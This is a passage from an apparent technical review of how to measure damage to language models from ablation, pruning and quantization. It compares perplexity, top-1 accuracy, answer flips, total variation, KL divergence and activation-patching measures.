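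Rankings by perplexity can also depend on small choices in the set-up. Cunegatti and colleagues' method redistributes the pruning across layers and rows, using a small sample of calibration text to decide where to prune more. At 70% sparsity, it seemed to harm OPT 6.7B when tested on WikiText2, giving a perplexity of 172.6 compared with 157.5 for plain Wanda. On C4, however, its perplexity was 84.0, far better than Wanda's 260.1. Across three samples of calibration text, its WikiText2 perplexity averaged 105.5 with a standard deviation of 60.7. For LLaMA 7B, the average was 22.7 and the standard deviation 2.3, so not all heavily pruned models are this unstable.

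### Removing a single weight

A model does not need to lose most of its weights to collapse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found individual weights whose removal ruins a model, and called them super weights. They lie in an MLP's output matrix, usually in an early layer. A super weight produces one enormous activation, which the residual stream then carries through the rest of the model. This is what happened in the original LLaMA 7B:

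| Change to the model | WikiText2 perplexity | Loss | Mean of seven benchmarks | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 1.74 | 70.11% | 73.51% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 1.81 | 69.22% | 69.88% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 7.10 | 35.14% | 0.52% |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 721 | 6.58 | 50.09% | 12.79% |

In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage without being given options, so it is the closest of the benchmarks to top-1 next-token accuracy. When the super weight was removed, the model's score fell almost to zero on LAMBADA but stayed a little above chance on the multiple-choice benchmarks, such as 39.60% on ARC-Easy.

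Removing the super weight seems to have pushed the model towards guessing common tokens. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the probability of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%. Its loss of 7.10 nats is close to the 7.3 estimated for guessing from token frequencies alone. Such guesses are almost never correct on LAMBADA, because the last words it tests are rarely so common. They are sometimes correct on ordinary text, so top-1 accuracy there would probably have stayed at several percent.

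The last row of the table shows how much an estimate of recovery depends on the measure. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but put the large activation back where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost benchmark accuracy. Two of the seven recovered scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, and without them the figure is 31%. Restoring the activation recovered only about 10% of the rise in loss, measured in nats. By both measures, the activation is only part of the explanation.

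Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. Three of them gave finite perplexities:

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |

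The two OLMo models had almost the same perplexity after the damage, but OLMo-7B still answered most questions correctly while the other scored at about chance. Phi-3-mini had the lowest perplexity of the three but did much worse on the questions than OLMo-7B. Subramanian and colleagues argue that perplexity reflects OLMo-7B's collapse more directly, because a model can still choose among four fixed answers when it can no longer write. That is reasonable if the model has to write, but perplexity would mislead someone who only uses the model to choose between given answers.

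In Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, the computed perplexity was infinite and accuracy fell to about 25%. Perplexity can't distinguish between two models when it is infinite for both. A few extreme tokens can make perplexity overflow, so an infinite value doesn't prove that every prediction failed.

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and point out that LLaMA 7B's is not its largest weight.

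### Collapses in newer models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, caused similar collapses in 21 models by zeroing a handful of neurons. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when they added noise to the input, then zeroed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This stopping rule meant that every set of neurons they found raised perplexity a lot, but some increases were far larger than tenfold. Zeroing seven neurons raised Llama-3.3-70B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.41 to 3.86 million, and zeroing three raised Gemma-7B's from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹.

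In nats, those final losses are about 15.2 for Llama and 50.2 for Gemma. A uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.5. By the formula at the start of this section, the logit of Gemma's top-ranked token must therefore have been at least 37.7 higher than the actual token's, on average. Gemma's output is far more confidently wrong than Llama's, but Gemma is not necessarily more broken, because the extra 35 nats make no difference to a user if both models write nonsense.

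Qin and colleagues also give an example of a model failing suddenly. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and zeroed its three critical neurons one after another.

| Neurons zeroed | Probability of "Paris" | Rank | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | 30,698 | 12.2 |

Loss gave some warning of the failure at the second step, when top-1 accuracy had not changed. At the third step, the failure was visible in both loss and top-k accuracy for any k below 30,698. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that loss is more useful for detecting a coming collapse than for measuring it afterwards.

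Mixture-of-experts models can collapse in the same way. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three others raised it only to 8.71. Without the first three, the model repeated itself and could no longer reason. The damaged OLMo-7B could still answer science questions, although its perplexity was about 700 times as high. The two papers may compute perplexity differently, but a gap that large suggests that there is no single perplexity above which every model is useless.

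In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports that zeroing three weights inside those experts made a Qwen3 model write gibberish. Asked about a noodle restaurant, it replied with "Oh Oh" and a long string of asterisks. The other mixture-of-experts models he tested stayed coherent without their candidate super weights. The damaged Qwen3 model still scored above chance on a sample of 570 MMLU questions. Wesel attributes this to the scoring, which compared only the logits of A, B, C and D. The right letter could have the highest logit of the four even if all four were very unlikely.

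Damage can also build up more gradually in recent models when the pruning avoids the critical parts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removes the expert neurons that seem least important across several domains. With one version of its method, Qwen3 kept 97% of its original performance after losing 10% of those neurons, 93% after losing 25%, and 61% after losing half. Qwen3.6 kept 99%, 98% and 84% at the same levels.

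Percentages like these can hide how much of the remaining accuracy could come from guessing. If the original model scored 80% on a four-option test, random answers would score 25%, or 31% of its performance. A model that kept 61% of the original performance would score 49%. That is 24 points above chance, compared with the original 55, so it would have kept only 43% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

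### Telling badly damaged models apart

Some differences between collapsed models reflect the abilities they have left. If two models both beat the frequency guesser on loss, and the gap between them is larger than the variation between seeds, the one with the lower loss probably makes better use of its input. For example, when 90% of the attention neurons in OPT 1.3B were ablated, its loss was 6.33 with peak ablation and 6.90 with zero ablation, with spreads of 0.04 and 0.10, and its accuracy was also better with peak ablation.

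A difference of a few points in top-1 accuracy near the floor is harder to interpret, even when it is far too large to be chance. With 100,000 predictions, the sampling error on an accuracy of 4% is only about 0.06 percentage points if the predictions are independent. But a model that predicts a comma at every position scores the comma's share of the text, while one that always predicts a rarer token scores less. The gap between them would be statistically significant but no more meaningful than the gap between always answering "yes" and always answering "no" on BoolQ. Counting how many different tokens a model ever ranks first would reveal such constant predictions, and excluding the most common tokens, as Skip50 does, would remove most of the accuracy they gain.

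A more direct test is to score the damaged model twice, once with the true context and once with a context taken from another document. If the loss is the same both times, the model no longer uses the context, regardless of its accuracy. Keeping the last few tokens of the true context and replacing everything before them would isolate the model's use of distant text.

A low score can also come from a fault that is easy to correct. Wesel found that at ordinary temperatures, the Qwen3 model without its super weights often ended its message at once. Suppose an ablation only gave the end-of-message marker just over half of the probability at every position and shrank all other probabilities by the same factor. On a text without such markers, top-1 accuracy would fall to zero, because the marker would always rank first. Loss would rise by only about 0.69 nats (ln 2), and top-2 accuracy would equal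 the original model's top-1 accuracy. Blocking that one token would restore the original predictions exactly.

A small repair can undo much of the damage to an ablated model. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about OLMo-1B, describes deleting the super weight and then training a patch to a single row of a weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight. Some of that recovery could be new learning, because the repair involved training. But one row is a tiny part of a model with over a billion weights, so most of the repaired model's ability must have survived in the unchanged weights, even while the damaged model's perplexity was in the tens of thousands.

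## How many predictions change while the average score stays the same?

An ablated model can match the original model's accuracy and still make different mistakes, because accuracy depends only on the number of correct predictions. Suppose a model predicts 55,000 of 100,000 tokens correctly, and an ablation changes its top choice at 17,000 positions. Accuracy stays at 55% if the model gains as many correct predictions as it loses.

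| Change in the top choice | Positions |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 6,000 |
| Wrong to right | 6,000 |
| Wrong to a different wrong token | 5,000 |

Top-1 accuracy is still 55%, although the most probable token changed at 17% of positions.

Changes in loss also cancel, but not completely. Suppose two tokens each come next half the time, the original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and an ablation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The loss falls by 0.18 nats when the first token comes next and rises by 0.22 when the second does. On average, the loss rises by 0.02 nats, about a tenth of the change at any one position.

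Dutta and colleagues saw this pattern in models after quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. On Wikipedia text, the log-probabilities of the actual tokens looked like the original model's with symmetric noise added. Perfectly symmetric noise would leave perplexity unchanged. But if the text follows the original model's probabilities, the noise cannot be perfectly symmetric, because the expected rise in loss is the KL divergence, which is never negative. With enough text, the loss would therefore show some damage, but far less than the changes at single positions.

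Most studies of changed predictions use quantization, so their results may not all carry over to ablation.

### Flip rate, answer flips and total variation

The flip rate, the share of positions where the most probable token changes, is 17% in the example above. It includes changes from one wrong token to another, because these also change the text that greedy decoding produces.

Answer flips are the equivalent for benchmark questions. Dutta and colleagues count a flip when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not when it changes from one wrong option to another. By that rule, the example would have 12% flips. Including changes between wrong options would have raised their counts by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by 43% on MMLU.

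Total variation measures how much probability moved, whether or not the top choice changed:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the factor of ½ avoids counting probability twice when it moves from one token to another. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use 1 − TV as their main measure of fidelity. This measure is the highest probability that a token sampled from one model matches a token sampled from the other, over all ways of sharing randomness between the two draws. With a total variation of 0.01, the tokens can match 99% of the time. Helcig et al. find this easier to interpret than a KL divergence in nats, which has no upper limit.

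These measures need different things from the original model:

| Measure | What it needs from the original model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or loss on a text | Nothing, except its score for comparison |
| Answer flips | Which questions it answered correctly |
| Flip rate | Its top token at every position |
| Total variation or KL divergence | Its probabilities at every position |

For 100,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, the last row requires storing five billion probabilities, while the flip rate requires 100,000 tokens. A researcher can store much less than the full set of probabilities. Felicio kept only the probabilities of the original model's 64 most probable tokens and the total probability of the rest, and found that using the full vocabulary raised total variation by a median of 0.1%.

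A small share of predictions also flips without any damage to the model. In one of Felicio's checks, two software implementations of the same original model gave different top tokens at roughly 0.2% of positions because they round numbers differently. The check covered only 1,024 positions, so that figure comes from about two flips.

### Why gains and losses nearly balance

The main evidence on answer flips comes from experiments by Dutta and colleagues (2024), who used chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, they report that accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and left activations at 16, produced a negligible number of flips.

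They found the same thing in two experiments closer to ablation. When they removed the last layers of Llama 2 13B one after another, answer flips on MMLU rose almost linearly from the start, while accuracy hardly changed at first. When they pruned the model's weights with Wanda, flips rose steadily with little change in accuracy.

About as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, although a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than it repairs a wrong one, since a four-option question has three wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average gap of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse a small gap, so wrong answers change more often. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 5.0%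 of this model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

When a wrong answer changes, it also becomes right more often than the one time in three expected by chance. If gains and losses are equal, 50 of every 100 flips are from wrong to right. The 43% figure for MMLU adds 43 changes from one wrong option to another, so 50 of the 93 changed wrong answers, or 54%, became right. A likely reason is that when the model narrowly picks a wrong answer, the right one is often its second choice.

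Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Quantization changes 5.0% of the correct answers, so 30 become wrong. It also changes 13.2% of the 400 wrong answers, or about 53, and about 29 of these become right. Accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, although 5.9% of all answers switch between right and wrong.

When the damage is heavy, newly right answers no longer offset newly wrong ones. An 8-bit scheme that also quantizes activations changed 36.4% of Yi 34B's right answers and 55.2% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, the gains could have matched the losses only if the original model had answered no more than about 60% of the questions correctly.

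Ranking the quantized models by answer flips on MMLU gave almost the same order as ranking them by KL divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Someone who can only record right and wrong answers could therefore use flips in place of KL divergence on that benchmark. Flips were rarer on easier tests. The same 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but 3% to 6% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, so flip rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

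### The first token that differs

For text that a model writes itself, the position of the first change can matter more than the number of changes, since everything after it has a different context. Deiseroth and colleagues measure this position in three steps:

1. The original model continues a prompt by greedy decoding.
2. The compressed model reads the prompt and that continuation in a single pass, under teacher forcing.
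3. The score is the number of tokens before the first position where the compressed model's top choice differs from what the original wrote.

Teacher forcing locates the first difference exactly, because up to that point the compressed model would have written the same tokens as the original and so had the same context. A second measure, the share of divergent tokens, counts all the differences in the continuation. Dividing this count by the number of tokens gives the flip rate on the original model's own text.

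In one test, Deiseroth and colleagues pruned 0.1% of the weights in each component of a Llama 2 model, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones. Over 1,000 trials, the position of the first token that differed from the original model's output distinguished the two kinds of pruning, while perplexity did no better than guessing.

They also used several measures to choose which 16 components of Llama 2 7B to store in 4 bits.

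| Measure used to choose components | WikiText2 perplexity | Tokens before the first difference |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 5.472 | – |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 5.511 | 45 |
| Perplexity on the original's own continuations | 5.476 | 137 |
| First differing token | 5.475 | 205 |

The last two models differ by 0.001 in perplexity, but one of them reproduces the original's text for about 50% longer. The comparison favours the last model, because its selection method optimises the measure used to score it. It still shows that models with nearly equal perplexity can differ a lot in how soon they depart from the original.

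The position of the first difference doesn't measure how much the outputs differ after it. A compressed model would score 10 whether it swapped one synonym for another at token 10 and agreed at every other position, or started to write nonsense there. This measure is also sensitive to a very small flip rate. If 1% of tokens flipped independently, the chance of 100 matching tokens in a row would be only 37%.

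### Total variation as a guide to the flip rate

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence but no flip rate. Felicio asked how many changed predictions such a number implies, using 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations were of nine kinds:

- four ways of quantizing weights or the model's stored attention data, from simple rounding to the more elaborate GPTQ and AWQ
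- three ways of pruning single weights (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT)
- removal of whole layers
- random noise added to the weights.

The test texts included school maths problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles. For most of them, the original model wrote a continuation by greedy decoding, and both models then scored it under teacher forcing. For one set, they scored the actual Wikipedia text instead.

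The flip rate was almost equal to the average total variation. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the altered copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. If a report gives a total variation of 0.05, the flip rate is therefore probably between about 4.5% and 6.5%. The ratio was about 1.00 on the maths problems and 1.21 on the actual Wikipedia text, where models are less certain.

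Nothing in the definitions forces this. One relation always holds, though: at any position where the top token changes, the total variation must be at least half the gap δ between the original's two highest probabilities. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose A was the original's top token and another token, B, is on top afterwards. B started at least δ behind A, so the probability A lost and the probability B gained must together be at least δ. All tokens that lost probability lost a total equal to the total variation, and all tokens that gained probability gained the same total. A's loss and B's gain can therefore each be no larger than the total variation, which gives

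δ ≤ 2 × TV

Felicio checked this at 2.76 million positions with flips and found no exception. Averaged over a text, it becomes

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 × (average TV) / h

for any h above 0, where F(h) is the share of positions with a gap smaller than h. This allows far more flips than compression usually causes. If 5% of positions have a gap below 0.1 and the average total variation is 0.01, the limit is 5% + 20% = 25%, whereas a ratio near one predicts about 1%. The altered models reached a median of 16% of their limits.

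The ratio is near one because of how language models distribute probability. In the simplest case, only two tokens are plausible at each position, and small gaps of every size between them are equally common. Small random changes to the logits then raise the flip rate and total variation at exactly the same rate. Real text differs from this case in two ways that roughly offset each other. Very small gaps are more common than slightly larger ones, which raises the number of flips. But tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises total variation without causing flips. Felicio calculated the effect of purely random logit noise on each original model, and this predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%.

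If an ablation doesn't act like random noise, the ratio of flip rate to total variation can be very different. Removing the entropy neurons described earlier changes a model's confidence but rarely its top token, so the ratio would be close to zero. The other extreme is the earlier example of a model that gives just over half of its probability to the end-of-message marker at every position. Its flip rate is 100% and its total variation is about 0.5, so its ratio is about two.

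### Why flips grow as the square root of KL divergence

KL divergence converts less directly to a number of flips. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a logit difference of 0.405, and damage narrows that difference.

| Reduction in the logit gap | New probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.576 and 0.424 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.551 and 0.449 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
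| 0.4 | 0.501 and 0.499 | 0.099 | 0.0196 |

Doubling the reduction doubles total variation but quadruples KL divergence. The prediction flips once the reduction passes 0.405, at which point total variation is 0.1, half of the original gap in probability.

KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, while the logit gap between the top two tokens shifts in proportion to it. The top token changes only at positions where the original gap was smaller than the shift. If small gaps of every size are equally common, doubling the disturbance doubles the number of these positions and quadruples the KL divergence. The number of changed predictions is therefore proportional to the square root of KL divergence.

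In the measurements, flips grew as KL divergence raised to a power between about 0.46 and 0.58, depending on the model and text. The power differed reliably from one half in 30 of 52 cases. Felicio attributes the deviations to large gaps being rarer than small ones, which lowers the power, and to a third token sometimes overtaking the first two, which raises it.

Because of the square root, KL divergence falls by a larger proportion than the number of flips. Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained to withstand 4-bit storage. Their KL divergence was 29% to 57% of that of ordinary 4-bit copies, but they had 55% to 77% as many flips.

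### The same KL divergence on different texts

The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL divergence varied about fourfold across models and texts, from 0.130 to 0.565. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, whose square root is 0.1, the flip rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7%. For a single model, changing only the text changed the ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

Most of that variation comes from averaging. Suppose two texts both have an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has exactly 0.01. In the second, a tenth of the tokens have 0.1 and the rest have none. At a single token, total variation distance was typically a little under half the square root of KL divergence. With a factor of 0.47, the average total variation distance is 0.47 × √0.01 = 0.047 for the first text and 0.1 × 0.47 × √0.1 = 0.015 for the second. The first text should have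 about three times as many flips as the second, with the same average KL divergence.

Maths problems resemble the second text and ordinary prose is closer to the first, as the earlier concentration figures showed. Total variation avoids this problem because it is roughly proportional to the disturbance at each token, so averaging does not distort the total.

Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure of divergence was lower for the model with more flips.

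| Models compared | KL divergence wrong | Total variation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model and same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

So KL divergence is a good way to rank ablations of one model on one text, which is what most ablation studies do. Comparing its values across papers is unreliable.

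In speculative decoding, total variation predicted how many greedy draft tokens the larger model would accept with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. Estimates from KL divergence were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths problems and by about 18% to 22% on code.

### Predictions that failed

Two further tests used criteria that Felicio had fixed before generating the data. The first used a new kind of text, Python programs written by eight of the original 19 models. Two of its five predictions held for all eight models. Flips grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05. The accepted range for that ratio was wide, from 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the results is stronger evidence than the fact that they fell within the range.

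The other three predictions concerned KL divergence, and each failed for at least half of the models. One was that every kind of alteration would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve. It failed for all eight models, with deviations as large as 43%. This criterion was stricter than the claim it tested, since only 38% of the earlier cases would have met it. But the typical deviation had tripled, from 2.4% to 7.5%. It was 2.7% when total variation replaced KL divergence, though Felicio made that comparison only after seeing the results. On code, KL divergence understated the flips caused by pruning half the weights, because pruning affected more tokens than the other alterations did.

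The second test added three new models and the software that people use to run compressed models. The ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 models compressed for that software. On code, the median fell below the minimum of 0.99 set in advance for two models, to 0.905 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for another. When total variation was used to carry results from one text to another, its median error for Mistral-Nemo was 15.6%, above the permitted 10%, although KL divergence was off by 51.8%. One 8-bit format produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs and remains untested.

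The main results apply to KL divergences from 0.001 to about 2 nats. Even within that range, the square root of the divergence underestimates flips above 0.25 nats. In models with 2 bits per weight, KL divergence reached 8 to 18 nats and 94% to 100% of top tokens changed, so the flip rate could rise almost no further. Flips per unit of total variation still stayed within 25% of their usual value. Many of the badly damaged models in the previous section would probably fall outside the tested range.

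The biggest gap in the evidence on ablation is that only 24 of the 802 altered copies had whole layers removed, and none had selected heads or neurons ablated. Layer removal also departed furthest from the shared curve, with about 5.5% fewer flips than predicted from KL divergence. The difference is small, but researchers who ablate chosen components should count flips directly instead of estimating them.

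### Large shifts without flips, and flips without a change in quality

Total variation and answer flips can disagree completely. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested five models on four benchmarks at six levels of precision. They recorded answer flips, and they also measured total variation for the single token that would follow each prompt. These are some of their results:

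| Model and benchmark | Precision | Accuracy | Answer flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, BoolQ | 2-bit | 62.2% → 62.2% | 0% | 0.270 |
| Gemma-2B, CausalBench | 4-bit | 50.1% → 48.9% | 98.73% | 0.166 |
| Gemma-2B, CausalBench | 2-bit | 50.1% → 48.6% | 4.60% | 0.269 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 2-bit | 44.3% → 62.2% | 72.29% | 0.262 |

In the first row, 27% of the probability moved but no answers changed, because Gemma answered "yes" to every question before and after quantization. In the second, Gemma went from always giving one answer to almost always giving the other, so nearly every answer flipped. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points because CausalBench has two possible answers, each correct about half the time. At 2 bits, more probability moved but few answers flipped.

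These results are consistent with the ratio near one because the two columns measure different things. Qamar and colleagues compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt, but chose each answer by comparing the likelihoods of the given options. If those options have little probability, their order can reverse with almost no change in total variation. The flip rate at the same position could also be zero despite a large shift, as in the earlier A/B/C/D example, where half of the probability moved and A remained the most likely.

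*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both models are 60% accurate, this share can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In one of the paper's examples, Vicuna 7B scored 52% on the Winogrande benchmark both before and after quantization, but the two versions were both right on only 29.4% of the questions. Each version was right on another 22.6% that the other got wrong, so 45.2% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. But Winogrande has two options per question, so 52% is close to guessing. Two models that guessed independently with that accuracy would both be right 27% of the time.

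Correctness agreement is easy to misread because it depends on accuracy as well as change. A model with 60% accuracy has a correctness agreement of only 60% with an exact copy of itself. Rababah and colleagues misread it when they convert an agreement of 68.2% into a flip rate of 31.8%, which counts questions that both models got wrong as flips. The accuracies they report for that case, 80.8% and 71.0%, imply a flip rate of 15.4%.

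None of these distance measures shows whether a change was for the worse. In the last row of the table, Llama's accuracy rose by 18 points while 72% of its answers flipped, but a model would get the same higher score by answering "yes" every time. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied 69 quantized copies of two recent models and found that KL divergence mainly reflects how much a copy disagrees with the original. KL divergence was only weakly related to whether the disagreements were improvements, and this relation varied by task.

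Researchers can recover some of that information by reporting gains and losses separately. In the example at the start of this section, they would report 6,000 of each. These counts would still leave out the 5,000 positions where one wrong token replaced another, and the new token might be a reasonable alternative to the actual one or nonsense.

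## Does the choice of measure change which parts of a model seem important?

Top-1 accuracy and cross-entropy loss can rank a model's parts differently because they respond to different kinds of damage. Many ablation studies produce such a ranking by removing each part separately, with the rest of the model intact, and using the size of the change in some measure as the part's importance score. Engineers prune the parts with the lowest scores, and interpretability researchers study those with the highest.

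Suppose a researcher tests two attention heads, X and Y, at four positions in a text. The table gives invented probabilities for the actual next token. At positions 1 and 2, another token has a slightly lower probability, 0.44, and removing Y raises it to 0.45, ahead of the actual token. At position 4, the original model already ranks a wrong token first.

| Model | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Top-1 accuracy | Loss |
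|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 75% | 1.03 |
| Without X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 75% | 2.18 |
| Without Y | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 25% | 1.04 |

By loss, X is about 100 times as important as Y. By top-1 accuracy, Y is very important and X doesn't matter at all.

On a long and varied text, Y would probably look less important, because most swaps between near-tied tokens would cancel out. These swaps may not cancel out on a narrow task where the same kind of token is always right, and interpretability researchers often use such tasks.

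### Measures in activation patching

Activation patching reverses the usual ablation experiment. The researcher spoils the input and then repairs one component:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its saved activation from the clean prompt.

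If "Paris" is more likely in the third run than in the second, the component probably helps to produce that answer.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three measures of the recovery: the rise in the probability of "Paris", the rise in the logit difference (the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome"), and the fall in KL divergence from the clean run's next-token distribution.

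Zhang and Nanda tried these measures on GPT-2 Small with 500 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already identified the attention heads the model uses for this task. Two of them are "negative" heads, which make the right name less likely. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, influence which name later heads copy. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding random noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

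| Corruption | Measure | Negative heads detected | S-inhibition heads detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name changed | Probability | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Name changed | Logit difference | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Name changed | KL divergence | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Noise | Probability | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

Probability did not detect one negative head because a probability cannot fall below zero. After the name change, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The undetected head lowered it by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027. With noise, the right name had a probability of 0.13, so it could fall further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability dropped to 0.0005. Probability then detected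 neither negative head, while the logit difference still detected them.

Loss would handle this case better than probability, since it depends on ratios. A fall from 0.03 to 0.008 adds 1.3 nats, as much as a fall from 0.75 to 0.2. Top-1 accuracy would do worse, because it can barely drop if the right name almost never ranks first. In ordinary ablation, the difficulty arises when the right answer already has a high probability. Removing a harmful head makes that answer more likely, but if its probability is already 0.99, accuracy cannot improve and the loss can fall by only 0.01 nats. The logit difference avoids this problem because it has no limit in either direction.

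Zhang and Nanda also prefer the logit difference because it ignores components that raise both names equally. Suppose removing a head cuts the probability of "Mary" from 0.60 to 0.06 and that of "John" from 0.06 to 0.006. The loss rises by 2.3 nats, and some other word may now rank first, but the logit difference stays the same. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names, but a researcher who used the logit difference to study what the model needs in order to write a name at all would miss an essential head.

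The measure can also affect how well an experiment supports a theory. Meng and colleagues (2022) proposed that models recall a fact while processing the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL by restoring MLP outputs at different tokens. When they swapped the subject for another, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they added noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference.

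Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, but later work also suggests that the choice of measure matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites studies in which the measure and the method of corruption materially changed the results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide that Nanda co-wrote, recommends using several measures and relying most on the logit difference where they disagree. According to the guide, the choice matters most in exploratory work, and all measures are expected to agree when researchers only want to confirm that they have found the right components.

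### Layers that seem to do nothing

Some importance scores don't use the model's predictions. A popular score for a layer is one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors, averaged over many tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores close to zero and looks safe to remove.

A layer can be important even when its relevance score, based on cosine similarity, is low. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that removing the lowest-scoring layer can reduce a transformer's accuracy on a dataset from 100% to zero, however small that layer's score is. This is possible because later layers can amplify a tiny change. In the open model OLMo, layer 16 has a very low score, but removing it lowers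 accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

They propose using the fall in accuracy itself, as a share of the original model's advantage over guessing:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

The formula counts any accuracy below chance as chance, so all layers whose removal reduces the model to guessing tie at 1.

Hinostroza and colleagues compared the cosine score with the change in accuracy for 28 middle layers in each of three models, on ten datasets. A perfect match would give a correlation of −1, but the correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. The cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and a substantially wrong one in 53.6%. The second figure is more informative, because even a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time by the first measure, and many layers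 may differ so little in accuracy that their true order is partly noise.

The choice of score also affects whether the same layers seem to matter for every task. Cosine scores look similar across datasets, but removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems and by only 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on the maths problems and lowered it by 6% on the coding problems.

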